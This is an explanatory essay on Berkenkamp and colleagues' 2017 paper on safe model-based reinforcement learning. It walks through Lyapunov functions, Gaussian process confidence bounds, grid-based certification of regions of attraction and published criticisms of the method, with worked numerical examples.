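# Berkenkamp et al. (2017), "Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees"

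## The problem and the tools needed to follow the paper

*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017), by Felix Berkenkamp, Matteo Turchetta and Andreas Krause of ETH Zurich and Angela Schoellig of the University of Toronto, appeared at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. It presents an algorithm that lets a learning controller experiment on a partly unknown physical system, improve from the results, and enlarge the set of states it can prove safe, without leaving that set. The safety guarantee holds with high probability, and only if several assumptions about the system are true.

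### Learning by trial on a machine that can break

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to control a system by acting on it and observing the results. At each time step t the system is in a state xₜ (for a car, perhaps its position, heading and speed). The program picks an action uₜ, and the system moves to the state xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ). The function f is called the dynamics. A policy π is a rule that picks an action for each state, and a cost r(x, u) measures how undesirable it is to take action u in state x. The program looks for the policy with the lowest total cost r(x₀, u₀) + ρr(x₁, u₁) + ρ²r(x₂, u₂) + …, where the discount factor ρ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later costs count for less. This would be an ordinary optimal control problem if f were known, but in reinforcement learning f is unknown and the program has to rely on data. Model-based methods use the data to estimate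 f, then use the estimate to choose a policy.

Reinforcement learning algorithms collect data by trying actions, and most choose them partly at random. This randomness ensures that every action is eventually tried, but a good policy is guaranteed only in the long run, and the policies used before then can be terrible. A terrible policy only loses points in a video game, but it can break a real robot. "Breaking your robot is only fun in simulation" was the motto of a talk by Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2018), *Safe model-based learning for robot control*.

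The 2017 paper uses the example of a self-driving car. Its software should improve over time, for instance by adapting to the driver's preferences, but every policy it runs while learning has to drive safely. Random exploratory actions would almost certainly cause a crash. Before each experiment, the learner therefore has to check whether the car could recover afterwards to a safe state, such as driving at a reasonable speed in the middle of the lane.

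Safe exploration means learning about an unknown system by trying actions, without ever causing a failure that cannot be undone. It is one of five problems that Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) set out in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential research agenda on accidents in machine learning. They grouped accidents by whether the designer specifies the wrong objective, has the right objective but finds it impractical to check often, or has the right objective but gets harmful behaviour because the learner acts on poor data or a poor model. Safe exploration belongs to the last group. In their example, an office-cleaning robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but should never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Amodei and colleagues acknowledged that engineers can often prevent such failures by hard-coding safe behaviour, as with a robot helicopter that climbs automatically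 whenever it gets too near the ground. This works only when there are few possible failures and the designers know them all.

Berkenkamp (2019), in his doctoral thesis *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, cites this agenda and reduces its division to two sources of unsafe behaviour. In the first, the designer can specify what safe means but doesn't know the environment in advance. In the second, the objective is missing or wrong, so the system would misbehave even with a perfect model of its environment. The thesis addresses only the first, on the ground that it is more tractable to analyse. The same limit applies to the 2017 paper, which became part of the thesis. Its guarantee protects against ignorance of the dynamics, but not against a badly chosen goal state, since the algorithm would still reliably steer the system there.

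### Safety as the ability to return

Berkenkamp and colleagues fix a goal state, which they place at the origin for convenience, and define safety as the system's ability to return to it. They formalize this with the region of attraction, a set of states from which the system, under a given policy, converges to the goal without leaving the set. Leaving the region counts as failure, so during learning a change of policy may not shrink the region, and an exploratory action may not push the system out of it.

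Control engineers also use another notion of safety, in which the system must avoid forbidden states. Neither notion implies the other, as Berkenkamp points out in the thesis. For example, a car could drive through oncoming traffic before returning to the middle of its lane. But if the whole region of attraction lies inside the permitted states, a system that starts in that region satisfies both requirements.

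A ball in a bowl shows how one can find a region of attraction. The ball's state is its position and velocity, and the goal state is the ball at rest at the bottom. A ball released halfway up the side rolls back and forth until it settles there, but one thrown hard enough goes over the rim and doesn't come back. The region of attraction contains only states from which the ball settles at the bottom. Checking the region directly would mean following every possible path forever.

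The ball's total energy, kinetic plus potential, is zero when the ball is at rest at the bottom and positive in every other state, and friction keeps reducing it. A ball with less energy than it needs to reach the rim will therefore never get over the rim, whatever route it takes. Height alone would not work here, because a rolling ball climbs the far side before it settles. Aleksandr Lyapunov turned this kind of reasoning into a general method in 1892. A Lyapunov function v assigns a number to each state, zero at the goal and positive elsewhere, and if v falls at every step, the system converges to the goal. The level set V(c) consists of all states where v is at most c. For the ball, these are all combinations of position and velocity with energy up to c. The decrease condition requires v to be lower at the next state than at the current one.

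The classical result, which appears as Theorem 1 in the 2017 paper, joins these pieces. Let v be a Lyapunov function, let the dynamics f be Lipschitz continuous (a bounded change of input produces a proportionally bounded change of output), and let π be a policy. If

v(f(x, π(x))) < v(x)

for every state x in V(c) other than the goal, with c > 0, then V(c) is a region of attraction. A system that starts in V(c) stays in V(c) and converges to the goal.

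If v is at most c now and lower at the next step, the next state is also in V(c), so the system cannot leave V(c). Since v keeps falling but cannot go below zero, it must approach some limit. If that limit were positive, then by continuity v would drop by at least some fixed positive amount per step on the states where it lies between the limit and c, and it would fall below the limit after finitely many steps. So the limit is zero, and v is zero only at the goal.

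The condition needs to hold on a whole level set because, in a region of another shape, the system could move to a lower value of v and still leave the region for unchecked states. Berkenkamp and colleagues also assume that the slope of v is zero only at the goal. This rules out a bowl with a second hollow and keeps every level set in one piece.

A made-up system with a one-dimensional state illustrates the theorem. Its dynamics are xₜ₊₁ = 1.5xₜ + 0.5xₜ³ + uₜ, so without control the state moves away from zero. With v(x) = x² and the policy π(x) = −x, the next state is 0.5x + 0.5x³, and v falls exactly when x is between −1 and 1. From 0.8 the system goes to 0.66, 0.47 and 0.29, while from 1.2 it goes to 1.46 and then 2.30. With the stronger policy π(x) = −1.5x, the next state is 0.5x³ and v falls for all x between about −1.41 and 1.41, so 1.2 is now a safe starting point. The region of attraction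 depends on the policy as well as the dynamics, so the choice of policy determines both how well the system performs and where it can safely go to collect data.

### Gaussian processes

The decrease condition contains f, which the learner does not fully know. The 2017 paper splits the dynamics into a prior model h, the approximate part that an engineer can write down from physics, and an unknown remainder g. For the remainder the authors mainly use a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction and an uncertainty for an unknown function at every input. The model starts from a kernel k(z, z′), a formula for how strongly the function's values at two inputs vary together; with the usual kernels, close neighbours vary together strongly and distant inputs hardly at all. It treats the values at any finite list of inputs as jointly Gaussian, which makes the update from data an exact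 calculation. With a prior mean of zero and n noisy measurements yₙ, the prediction μₙ and the variance σₙ² at an input z are

μₙ(z) = kₙ(z)(Kₙ + σ²I)⁻¹yₙ

σₙ²(z) = k(z, z) − kₙ(z)(Kₙ + σ²I)⁻¹kₙ(z)ᵀ

Here kₙ(z) lists the covariances between z and the measured inputs, Kₙ is the matrix of covariances among the measured inputs, I is the identity matrix and σ² is the variance of the measurement noise. If the prior standard deviation is 1 everywhere and the noise variance is 0.01, a single measurement reduces the standard deviation to about 0.44 at an input whose covariance with the measured one is 0.9. At an input with covariance 0.1, the standard deviation hardly changes. The second formula does not depend on the measured values, so for a given kernel and noise level the learner can compute in advance how much a measurement at some input would reduce the uncertainty.

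The interval μₙ ± βₙσₙ scales the standard deviation by a confidence multiplier βₙ. If βₙ is large enough, the intervals cover the true function everywhere with high probability. The learner can therefore require v to decrease even in the worst case the intervals allow. In the made-up system above, suppose the learner knows only that the coefficient of x³ lies between 0.3 and 0.8. Under the policy π(x) = −x, it can verify states up to about 0.79. If measurements narrow the range to between 0.45 and 0.55, the verified limit rises to 0.95, while the true limit is 1.

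### What existed before, and what the paper added

Gaussian processes had already made it possible to tune a fixed controller's parameters safely. This work built on SafeOpt, an algorithm that Sui, Gotovos and colleagues introduced in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2015). SafeOpt maximises an unknown function without ever sampling a point with a value below a safety threshold. It needs a small set of known safe points to start. Suppose the model gives a lower bound ℓ on the value at a point x, and the function changes by at most L, its Lipschitz constant, per unit of distance. Then every point within distance d of x is also safe if ℓ − Ld is at or above the threshold. Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on film recommendation and on stimulation patterns for patients with spinal cord injuries.

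In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) applied a modified SafeOpt to a real quadrotor. Each point was a setting of the controller's parameters, and its value was the performance in a test flight. They used a minimum performance score as the safety criterion, reasoning that an unstable controller scores badly if the flight lasts long enough, and they tuned the controller without a failure. Their *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) allowed several separate safety constraints, and Amodei and colleagues cited it among the promising approaches to safe exploration. Such methods still usually need a safe set to start from, according to *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025).

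This kind of tuning treats each run as a single measurement and learns nothing about the dynamics within it. The 2017 paper criticizes this approach because the resulting policies suit only one task and someone has to reset the system between trials.

SafeOpt also assumes that any choice can follow any other, but a rover has to drive to the next place it inspects. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) handles this restriction for systems with finitely many states. The result of each action is known in advance, but the agent has to learn which states are safe. It may visit a state only if that state is safe with high probability, can be reached from states already proved safe, and has a safe path back. The paper tests the algorithm with a simulated rover on digital terrain maps. Requiring a safe path back is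 similar in spirit to the region of attraction, but the method does not cover robots with continuous states and partly unknown dynamics.

The closest earlier work is *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (2016), by Berkenkamp, Moriconi and colleagues. It covers continuous states and partly unknown dynamics, and it works in continuous time, where the decrease condition is that the rate of change of v is negative. A Gaussian process provides an upper bound on that rate. The algorithm finds the largest level set on which the bound is low enough, takes a measurement at the most uncertain state inside, and repeats. In simulation, this recovered more and more of the true region of attraction, but the policy was fixed from the start. In the made-up system with the policy π(x) = −x, such a method would approach the limit of 1 but would not reach 1.41, however much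 data it collected.

The 2017 paper's new step is to change the policy while learning. This is difficult because a certificate for the old policy does not carry over to the new one, so each new policy needs its own check before anyone relies on it. With a fixed policy, the learner only has to learn what happens in each state under the one action the policy takes there. To judge a different policy, it also needs to know what other actions would do, and it has to try some of them while the current policy can still bring the system back. Some earlier methods for safe reinforcement learning avoided this difficulty by assuming a backup policy that is safe everywhere, but Berkenkamp and colleagues remark that it is unclear how to find one. Their method starts from a safe policy that has to work only in a small set of states around the goal.

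## What must be supplied before learning starts

The safe-learning guarantee depends on five things: the initial safe policy, a deterministic system whose full state can be observed, limits on how fast the dynamics and the policy can change, a statistical model with trustworthy bounds, and a Lyapunov function. Berkenkamp and colleagues list only the limits on change and the trustworthy model as numbered assumptions, and state the other three in the running text.

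### A deterministic system with a known part

The user first writes the dynamics as f(x, u) = h(x, u) + g(x, u), where h is the prior model and g is the unknown remainder. This reduces the data needed, because the learner only has to learn the errors in h. A crude h leaves more to learn, but the guarantee still holds as long as the bounds on g allow for those errors. The same state and action must always lead to the same next state, and the learner must be able to observe the whole state, though its measurements of the dynamics may be noisy.

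Wind or another random disturbance that acts at every step violates this assumption. Berkenkamp points out in his thesis that the state can then never converge to the goal. He allows such noise in the data there but analyses stability only for the noise-free system. The user would see the state jitter around the goal. That may be harmless, but near the edge of the certified region, the same disturbance could push the system out. A hidden variable, such as the temperature of a motor, would instead make the same observed state and action give different results on different days.

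### Limits on how fast things can change

The user also needs Lipschitz constants for h, g and the policy. In a discontinuous system, a slight change of policy could produce completely different behaviour, and a measurement in one state would provide no information about nearby states. With these constants, it is also enough to check safety on a finite grid of states.

The user can find a constant for h by differentiating its formula over a bounded set of states. In the made-up system of the previous section, the slope with the action held fixed is 1.5 + 1.5x². This is at most 4.875 for x between −1.5 and 1.5, but no constant works for all x. The user designs the policy and, if it is a neural network, can compute a conservative constant from its weights.

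The constant for the remainder g is harder to find, because nobody knows g's formula. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) reject estimating it from data where failure is unacceptable, because the estimate requires trials that would already have to be safe. According to *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, physical knowledge or a detailed simulation can sometimes supply a constant instead.

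Some systems have no finite Lipschitz constant. For example, a walking robot's velocity changes almost instantly when its foot hits the ground. The first of the paper's three conference reviewers raised a related problem: safety in many real systems has the form "everything is fine as long as you don't push /this/ button", which a smooth measure of safety describes badly.

### Bounds that hold everywhere at once

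The third requirement concerns the statistical model. With probability at least 1 − δ,

‖f(x, u) − μₙ(x, u)‖₁ ≤ βₙσₙ(x, u)

must hold for every state, every action and every number of measurements n. Here μₙ is the predicted next state (h plus the learned correction), the left side adds up the errors over the state's coordinates, and σₙ adds up the standard deviations. This is much stronger than having a 95% interval at each input. Out of a thousand such intervals, about fifty would miss the true value on average, and one miss in the wrong place can invalidate a safety certificate.

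Any model that meets this requirement will do for safety. A user might trust an ensemble of neural networks, for example, though Berkenkamp concedes that such models are hard to analyse theoretically. For Gaussian processes there is a formula for the confidence multiplier:

βₙ = B_g + 4σ√(γₙ + 1 + ln(1/δ))

B_g is an upper limit on the complexity of g, in a sense explained below. σ is the noise level. The noise may always stay within σ in size, or it may exceed σ if large values are rare enough. The information capacity γₙ is the most information about g that can be gained from n rounds of measurement, over all choices of where to measure. It grows with n, but for common kernels it grows more slowly than n. δ is the probability of failure that the user accepts.

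Suppose B_g = 2, σ = 0.1, γₙ = 20 and δ = 0.05. The square root is then about 4.90, and βₙ is about 3.96. Cutting δ to 0.001, which raises the confidence level from 95% to 99.9%, increases βₙ only to 4.11. Doubling B_g instead increases it to 5.96.

B_g is an upper bound on the norm of g in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space. This space contains functions built by adding weighted copies of the kernel centred at different inputs, g(z) = Σ αᵢk(zᵢ, z), whose squared norm is Σ αᵢαⱼk(zᵢ, zⱼ). If k(z, z) = 1, a single bump of height 2 has norm 2. A function that swings from 2 to −2 between two inputs with covariance 0.9 has a norm of at least 8.9, because neighbouring bumps of opposite sign nearly cancel and need large weights. Choosing a small B_g therefore means assuming that g has few fast swings. B_g also limits the Lipschitz constant of g, so a value that is too small makes two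 of the five assumptions unreliable.

No finite set of measurements can confirm that B_g, the assumed upper bound on the norm of the unknown part of the dynamics, is large enough. Whatever the data, another function fits them equally well but has an extra narrow swing between the measured inputs, which gives it a higher norm. Data can show that B_g is too small only through measurements that fall outside the confidence bounds more often than noise explains, and these appear only where the system has already been.

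### Criticism of the complexity bound

Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, object first to replacing βₙ with a constant, which many practitioners do because the formula gives very wide bounds and γₙ is hard to evaluate. They list the 2017 paper as an example, since its experiment fixed βₙ at 2. A constant may work, but the guarantees derived from the formula no longer hold. Their own version replaces γₙ with a quantity computed from the inputs the learner has measured, and in their numerical examples the bounds are often tight enough to use. It still contains the complexity bound, and they admit that finding a value that is large enough without being far too large can be difficult. They leave a systematic method to future work.

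Fiedler and colleagues (2024) reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and found no practical way to derive an upper bound on it from engineering knowledge. They also tested bounds with a constant multiplier of 2 on 100 random functions of norm 10, drawing 10,000 noisy data sets of 100 measurements from each function. On average, the bounds failed somewhere in 2,727 of the 10,000 sets, though the number varied very widely between functions. The test was demanding because the measurements came from the interval between 0 and 1 while they checked the bounds from −2 to 2, but a safe learner also has to extrapolate.

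They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one such function with the same multiplier, and 2,862 runs tried an unsafe point. With a properly computed multiplier, no run did. This supports the formula, but the computed multiplier used the function's true norm, which a real user does not have. The kernel can also be wrong, because a function in one kernel's space may lie outside the space of another kernel from the same family with a different length scale. In 2019, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause developed an optimisation method that copes with a misspecified model, but Fiedler and colleagues warn that it may sample unsafe inputs.

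Others agree about the problem. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) makes the same complaint about SafeOpt, that the bound is hard to set in practice and any fixed guess leaves the algorithm without a formal guarantee. The proposed remedies fall into a few groups:

- **Use only a Lipschitz constant and a limit on the noise.** Fiedler and colleagues chose this for their own algorithm, LoSBO. If a measurement is off by at most E and the Lipschitz constant is L, the true value at distance d from it differs from the measured one by at most E + Ld. Such bounds would also satisfy the third requirement of the 2017 paper, which does not insist on Gaussian processes for safety. But the constant for g would then have to come from physics, and the paper's proof that exploration makes progress would no longer apply.
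- **Estimate the norm from data.** *PACSBO* (2024) does this for safe tuning, on the ground that a bound set too high makes the learner overly cautious and one set too low makes it unsafe. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) deliberately over-estimates the norm and proves safety for the resulting algorithm. Since data alone cannot bound the norm, any such proof has to rest on some further assumption about the function.
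- **Assume that g is a random draw from the Gaussian process**, as in *Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (2021). This removes B_g, but the guarantee then covers typical functions under the model instead of one fixed, possibly awkward, function.

None of these has made the assumption unnecessary. *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026) gives new bounds for safe control, but these still require an upper limit on the norm.

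### A Lyapunov function

The theory takes the Lyapunov function v as given. For a mechanical system, the energy is a good candidate, and numerical methods can compute others. In their experiment, Berkenkamp and colleagues instead used the value function, which reinforcement learning already produces. It is the total discounted cost of starting in a state and following the policy. It is zero at the goal if staying there costs nothing, and positive elsewhere if every other state has a positive cost.

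Their argument that it also falls at every step contains two slips. The paper has

v(x) = r(x, π(x)) + v(f(x, π(x))) ≤ v(f(x, π(x))),

which would mean that v never falls. The inequality sign should point the other way: the cost is positive, so the value at the next state is lower. The equation also omits the discount factor ρ, which the algorithm does use. With discounting, v(x) = r + ρv(x′), where x′ is the next state, and therefore

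v(x′) = (v(x) − r)/ρ.

So v falls only where the immediate cost r exceeds (1 − ρ)v(x), a weighted average of the present and all future costs. The weights shrink by the factor ρ at each step. If a state has a low immediate cost but leads to much higher costs, v does not fall there. For example, with ρ = 0.98, v = 10 and r = 0.1, v rises to about 10.10 at the next step.

A poor v does not make the algorithm unsafe, because the later grid check tests directly whether v decreases and rejects level sets where v may rise. It does make the certified region smaller, and the region stays small however much data comes in. The same check guards against another approximation, which is that the value function is computed for the model's mean prediction and not for the true dynamics.

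The reviewer quoted above had a different worry, that using one function to measure both cost and risk makes it hard to describe a task in which the most rewarding states lie right next to the most dangerous ones. On a racetrack, for example, the fastest line may pass close to the barrier, so the value function would have to be low on that line and climb steeply beside it. A steep v has a large Lipschitz constant, which makes the grid check stricter. The objection applies more to the experiment than to the theorems, which allow any Lyapunov function, but a user who wants to separate risk from cost has to find another Lyapunov function.

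### Fitting the Lyapunov function to the safe region

Even a valid v can leave much of the safe region uncertified, because the method certifies only level sets of v. The level sets of a quadratic v are ellipsoids, so if the true region of attraction has another shape, the largest ellipsoid that passes the check leaves out many safe states. Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause (2018), in *The Lyapunov Neural Network*, call this a shape mismatch and train v to reduce it.

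"The Lyapunov Neural Network" (Richards et al., 2018) defines v(x) = φ(x)ᵀφ(x), the squared length of the output of a neural network φ, so v is never negative. To make v zero only at the goal, x = 0, each layer is designed to output zero only when its input is zero. No layer may be narrower than the one before it, and the activation function, such as tanh, must be zero only at zero. The upper part of each weight matrix has the form GᵀG + εI with ε > 0, which ensures that the matrix maps only zero to zero, whatever values training gives G. v is therefore positive away from the goal throughout training, but we still need to check that it decreases under the dynamics.

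Training would be a classification problem if the true region of attraction were known. The network would be trained to keep v below a chosen level at the safe states and above it elsewhere, with a penalty wherever v fails to decrease at a safe state. The region is unknown, so Richards and colleagues work outwards from what they can certify. They find the largest level set that passes the check, enlarge it by some factor, and simulate sampled states forward for a fixed number of steps. States that end up inside the certified set count as safe, because the system returns to the goal from there. They then adjust the network and certify again.

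Richards and colleagues tested this on a simulated pendulum balanced upright by a fixed linear controller with limited torque. The network had three layers of 64 units. After 18 rounds, its certified set covered most of the true region, more than either a quadratic function from standard linear control design or a sixth-degree polynomial did. The comparison somewhat favors the network because they computed the other two functions for a pendulum without the torque limit, and they attribute the polynomial's small region to this omission.

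Nothing guarantees that the certified set converges to the true region. Training can get stuck, and the set can shrink from one round to the next, although each certificate remains valid. The forward simulation also needs the dynamics. Richards and colleagues suggest using a Gaussian process's mean prediction when the dynamics are unknown, but in their experiment they used the simulator's dynamics.

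### A first policy that works near the goal

The initial safe policy π₀ gives the learner its first safe actions and has to work only in a small starting set around the goal. A user can often design π₀ from the prior model, because most models are accurate near the goal and less accurate farther away. A typical example is a linear controller for a nearly upright pendulum.

The user must also supply a correct starting set. The idealised algorithm sets its initial bounds on the assumption that v decreases throughout this set under π₀. Later data can lower the upper bound but never raise it, so a mistaken starting set stays certified. On a real machine, the mistake could show as early as the first runs, when the state drifts away from the goal.

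Capone, Cosner and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration*, need no backup policy and can even use a prior model of zero. They define safety as staying inside a permitted set. When the model is too uncertain to certify any action, their controller takes the action with the best optimistic estimate and learns from the result. They prove that, with frequent enough measurements, the controller finds a certifiably safe action before the system reaches the set's boundary. The user must still supply the complexity bound, and must also know how fast the state can move and provide a function for which a safe action exists in every state, with some margin.

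## How the algorithm certifies a safe region and enlarges it

Berkenkamp and colleagues prove their theorems for an idealised algorithm. One of its steps is too hard to compute in general, so the pendulum experiment used an approximation. In each round, the algorithm bounds v at the next state and looks for the policy with the largest level set it can certify. It then finds the experiments that cannot take the system out of that set, runs the most informative one, and updates the model.

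A one-dimensional example illustrates every step. Let the true dynamics be f(x, u) = 1.2x + u for states between −1 and 1, with the policy u = −0.7x and v(x) = x². The policy halves the state at every step, so v falls from x² to 0.25x², a decrease of 0.75x². The learner does not know f. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that its predictions are exactly right, but that it can only guarantee them to within βσ, the confidence multiplier times the standard deviation.

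### Bounding v at the next state

If the predicted next state μ is off by at most βσ, and v changes by at most L_v per unit of distance, then v at the true next state lies within

v(μ) ± L_v βσ.

In the example, L_v = 2, the steepest slope of v(x) = x² between −1 and 1. From x = 0.5, the model predicts a next state of 0.25, where v is 0.0625. If βσ = 0.05, the upper bound on v at the next state is 0.0625 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.1625. This is below the current value, v(0.5) = 0.25, so v falls even in the worst case.

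Each round gives a new interval for every state-action pair. The new interval can be wider than the old one because the confidence multiplier grows with the number of measurements, so the algorithm keeps only the overlap of all the intervals so far. A pair that has passed a safety check therefore keeps passing it.

### From a grid to every state

No computer can check the decrease condition at infinitely many states one by one. Theorem 2 replaces it with a stricter condition on a finite grid, where every state lies within τ of some grid point. Write U(x, u) for the upper bound on v at the next state. The theorem requires

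U(x, π(x)) < v(x) − L_Δv τ, where L_Δv = L_v L_f (L_π + 1) + L_v,

at every grid point in V(c). If this holds, V(c) is a region of attraction with probability at least 1 − δ.

The margin L_Δv τ covers how much the one-step change in v can differ between a grid point and a state up to τ away. The value of v at the current state can differ by up to L_v τ, which gives the last term of L_Δv. The policy's action can differ by up to L_π τ, so state and action together can differ by up to (L_π + 1)τ. The next state can then differ by up to L_f (L_π + 1)τ, and its value under v by up to L_v L_f (L_π + 1)τ. In the example L_v = 2, L_f = 1.2 and L_π = 0.7, so L_Δv = 2 × 1.2 × 1.7 + 2 = 6.08. With τ = 0.01, v has to fall by more than 0.0608 at each grid point, after allowing for model error.

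This margin is generous. The true decrease, 0.75x², changes by at most 0.015 over a distance of 0.01, about a quarter of the allowance. The Lipschitz argument adds the change in v at the current state to the change at the next state, though here the two partly cancel. One of the three reviewers of Berkenkamp and colleagues' paper asked what the discretisation does to the guarantees. The theorem's answer is that a coarse grid leaves the guarantee valid but makes the certified region smaller. (Strictly, the check should also include grid points just outside V(c) when they are the nearest ones to states inside it. The printed condition omits them.)

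The example passes the check where 0.75x² is greater than 2βσ + 6.08τ:

| Grid spacing τ | Model error βσ | Passes with u = −0.7x | Some action could pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05 | \|x\| above 0.46 | \|x\| above 0.40 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | \|x\| above 0.31 | \|x\| above 0.27 |
| 0.001 | 0.005 | \|x\| above 0.15 | \|x\| above 0.13 |

More data and a finer grid both help, but neither can replace the other. Even with a perfect model, the policy would fail the check below about 0.28 on a grid with τ = 0.01.

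### The gap around the goal

The check fails near the goal in every row, although the system is stable there. At τ = 0.01 the required decrease is 0.0608, but v is already smaller than that when |x| is below 0.247, and it cannot decrease by more than its own value because it cannot go below zero. The same happens in any system, because some grid point lies within τ of the goal, where v is at most L_v τ, and the required decrease L_Δv τ is larger than this. So the condition in Theorem 2, taken literally, fails for every level set that contains such a grid point, unless the states near the goal are exempt.

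The idealised algorithm exempts the starting set by assumption. It pairs each state in the set with the action of the initial safe policy π₀ and sets the pair's first upper bound to v(x) − L_Δv τ, so these pairs pass from the start. The appendix explains that the comparison baseline includes the starting set to allow for initial policies that are safe but do not meet the strict requirement. The exemption is reasonable, but the bound it sets is false near the goal. At x = 0.1, the bound puts v at the next state below −0.05, while the true value is 0.0025. The appendix's claim that the bounds contain the true value with high probability therefore cannot hold for these pairs.

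Berkenkamp and colleagues' 2016 method for a fixed policy has the same gap. It adds the starting set to the certified region but still requires a strictly negative rate of change at every grid point of the level set, and the rate is zero at the goal.

Bobiti and Lazar (2016) had already pointed out, in *Sampling-based verification of Lyapunov's inequality for piecewise continuous nonlinear systems*, that a sampled check cannot succeed at the goal and becomes more conservative close to it. Their solution is to check only the ring between an inner set around the goal and the edge of the outer level set. They then need a separate proof that a system starting in the inner set stays there and converges to the goal, usually from a second Lyapunov function for the linearised dynamics. Because v keeps falling in the ring, the system must enter the inner set after finitely many steps, and the separate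 proof guarantees that it then converges. The whole outer level set is therefore a region of attraction.

The starting set in the 2017 method therefore has to cover every state near the goal where the check fails. In the first row of the table, it has to extend to 0.46. It can be smaller if measurements inside it reduce the model error enough, but at τ = 0.01 no amount of data would let a starting set that extends only to 0.2 meet the certified ring. The user would need a finer grid, and the uncovered radius shrinks only with the square root of τ.

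The policy also matters because the assumption about the starting set applies only to π₀, not to later policies. At grid points where no other action passes, the idealised algorithm makes a new policy match π₀, but this does not determine what the policy does between those points. Using π₀ throughout the starting set would solve this problem.

Without a separate proof of convergence near the goal, a weaker guarantee may still be available. With βσ = 0.05, the model guarantees that any state within 0.47 of the goal moves to within 0.285 of it, so the system stays close to the goal once it is near. This doesn't prove that the system reaches the goal, because a constant push of 0.05 is consistent with the same bounds and would make the state settle at 0.1. *Robustly Learning Regions of Attraction from Fixed Data* (2023) makes this point for continuous time: where the possible rates of change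 include zero, no Lyapunov function can satisfy the decrease condition, so the method excludes a neighbourhood of the goal. In 2016, Berkenkamp and colleagues assumed that the goal is an exact equilibrium of the true system, and remarked that without this assumption they could hope to prove only that the state stays bounded.

The difficulty also affects software that verifies systems with known equations. *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* (2023) excludes a very small region around the goal when it uses the solver dReal, and describes this as common practice. The resulting property is called ε-stability. *LyZNet* (2024) covers the centre with a quadratic Lyapunov function, because dReal's conservative arithmetic produces counterexamples there, and *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* (2026) uses a separate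 bound for the inner neighbourhood. *LLM2Cert* (2026) reports full local asymptotic stability for a system for which earlier work had verified only ε-stability. If the dynamics are partly unknown, a learner would also need reliable information about g close to the goal.

The distinction matters little for many machines, because a pendulum that stays within a fraction of a degree of upright is balanced for most purposes. But those tools exclude only a tiny region, whereas a coarse Lipschitz grid can exclude a large part of the state space.

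### Choosing the policy

After handling the centre, the algorithm collects every pair of a grid state and an action that passes the check. It then searches for the policy and level c that give the largest c such that, at every grid state in V(c), the state and the policy's action form one of these pairs. This step is too hard to compute in general because the search covers every policy with Lipschitz constant L_π.

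At x = 0.5 in the example, with τ = 0.01 and βσ = 0.05, actions between about −0.90 and −0.30 pass, so the policy's action of −0.35 passes narrowly. A weaker policy, u = −0.3x, passes only when |x| is above 0.89. The policy u = −1.2x sends every state to the goal in one step, but its steeper slope raises L_Δv to 7.28, so the limit on |x| falls only from 0.46 to 0.42.

It follows (Theorem 3) that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the certified level set lies inside the current policy's true region of attraction in every round. This probability covers all rounds together, so the risk does not add up as the policy changes.

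### Experiments that stay inside

To find a better policy, the learner also has to try other actions. The policy has to reduce v, but an exploratory action only has to keep the system in V(c), because the certified policy can take over at the next step and bring the system back.

Suppose the certified level is c = 0.64, which covers states up to 0.8 from the goal, and βσ = 0.05. At x = 0.7, v is 0.49 and the policy would choose the action −0.49. The action −0.2 leads to a predicted state of 0.64, with an upper bound of 0.51 on v. The algorithm allows this action because the bound is below c, even though v may rise. It rejects the action 0, which has a bound of 0.81 and would move the system to 0.84, outside the certified region. It also rejects −0.05 because the bound is 0.72, although the system would in fact land safely at 0.79. Once βσ falls to 0.005, that bound drops to 0.634 and the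 algorithm allows the action.

The version in the proofs is more cautious still. It works outwards from pairs it has already accepted, adding L_v L_f for each unit of distance (2.4 in the example), rather than applying this test directly to every pair. Starting from the policy's action −0.49 at x = 0.7, it can accept actions up to about −0.32 in the first round and −0.21 in the second, so it cannot accept −0.2 until the third. Berkenkamp and colleagues expand the set this slowly to make the analysis possible, and say that in practice the model's own predictions at nearby pairs are good enough.

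Among the accepted pairs, the algorithm measures the one with the widest interval for v at the next state. This measurement reduces the model's uncertainty at that pair and at related pairs, and the algorithm then begins the next round.

### What Theorem 4 proves about exploration

Theorem 4 adds the Gaussian process assumptions and gives three guarantees that hold jointly with probability at least 1 − δ. First, the certified level set always lies inside the current policy's true region of attraction. Second, no accepted experiment takes the system out of that region. Third, after finitely many measurements, the algorithm has accepted every state-action pair that an idealised algorithm could have accepted.

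Berkenkamp and colleagues call this competitor an oracle. It starts with the same set and Lipschitz constants as the algorithm, and it always finds the best policy in the class. At any state-action pair it can safely try, it determines v at the next state to within ε. It extends its set until nothing more qualifies. The algorithm accepts only pairs that an oracle with perfect accuracy (ε = 0) would also accept.

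The paper's third reviewer found it hard to match the theorem to the explanation below it, and asked how n\*, the number of measurements, is used. The question was fair, because the printed theorem defines n\* but then states all three parts for every n > 0. The comparison with the oracle can hold only from n\* onwards, as explained below the theorem, because the algorithm has hardly explored at the start.

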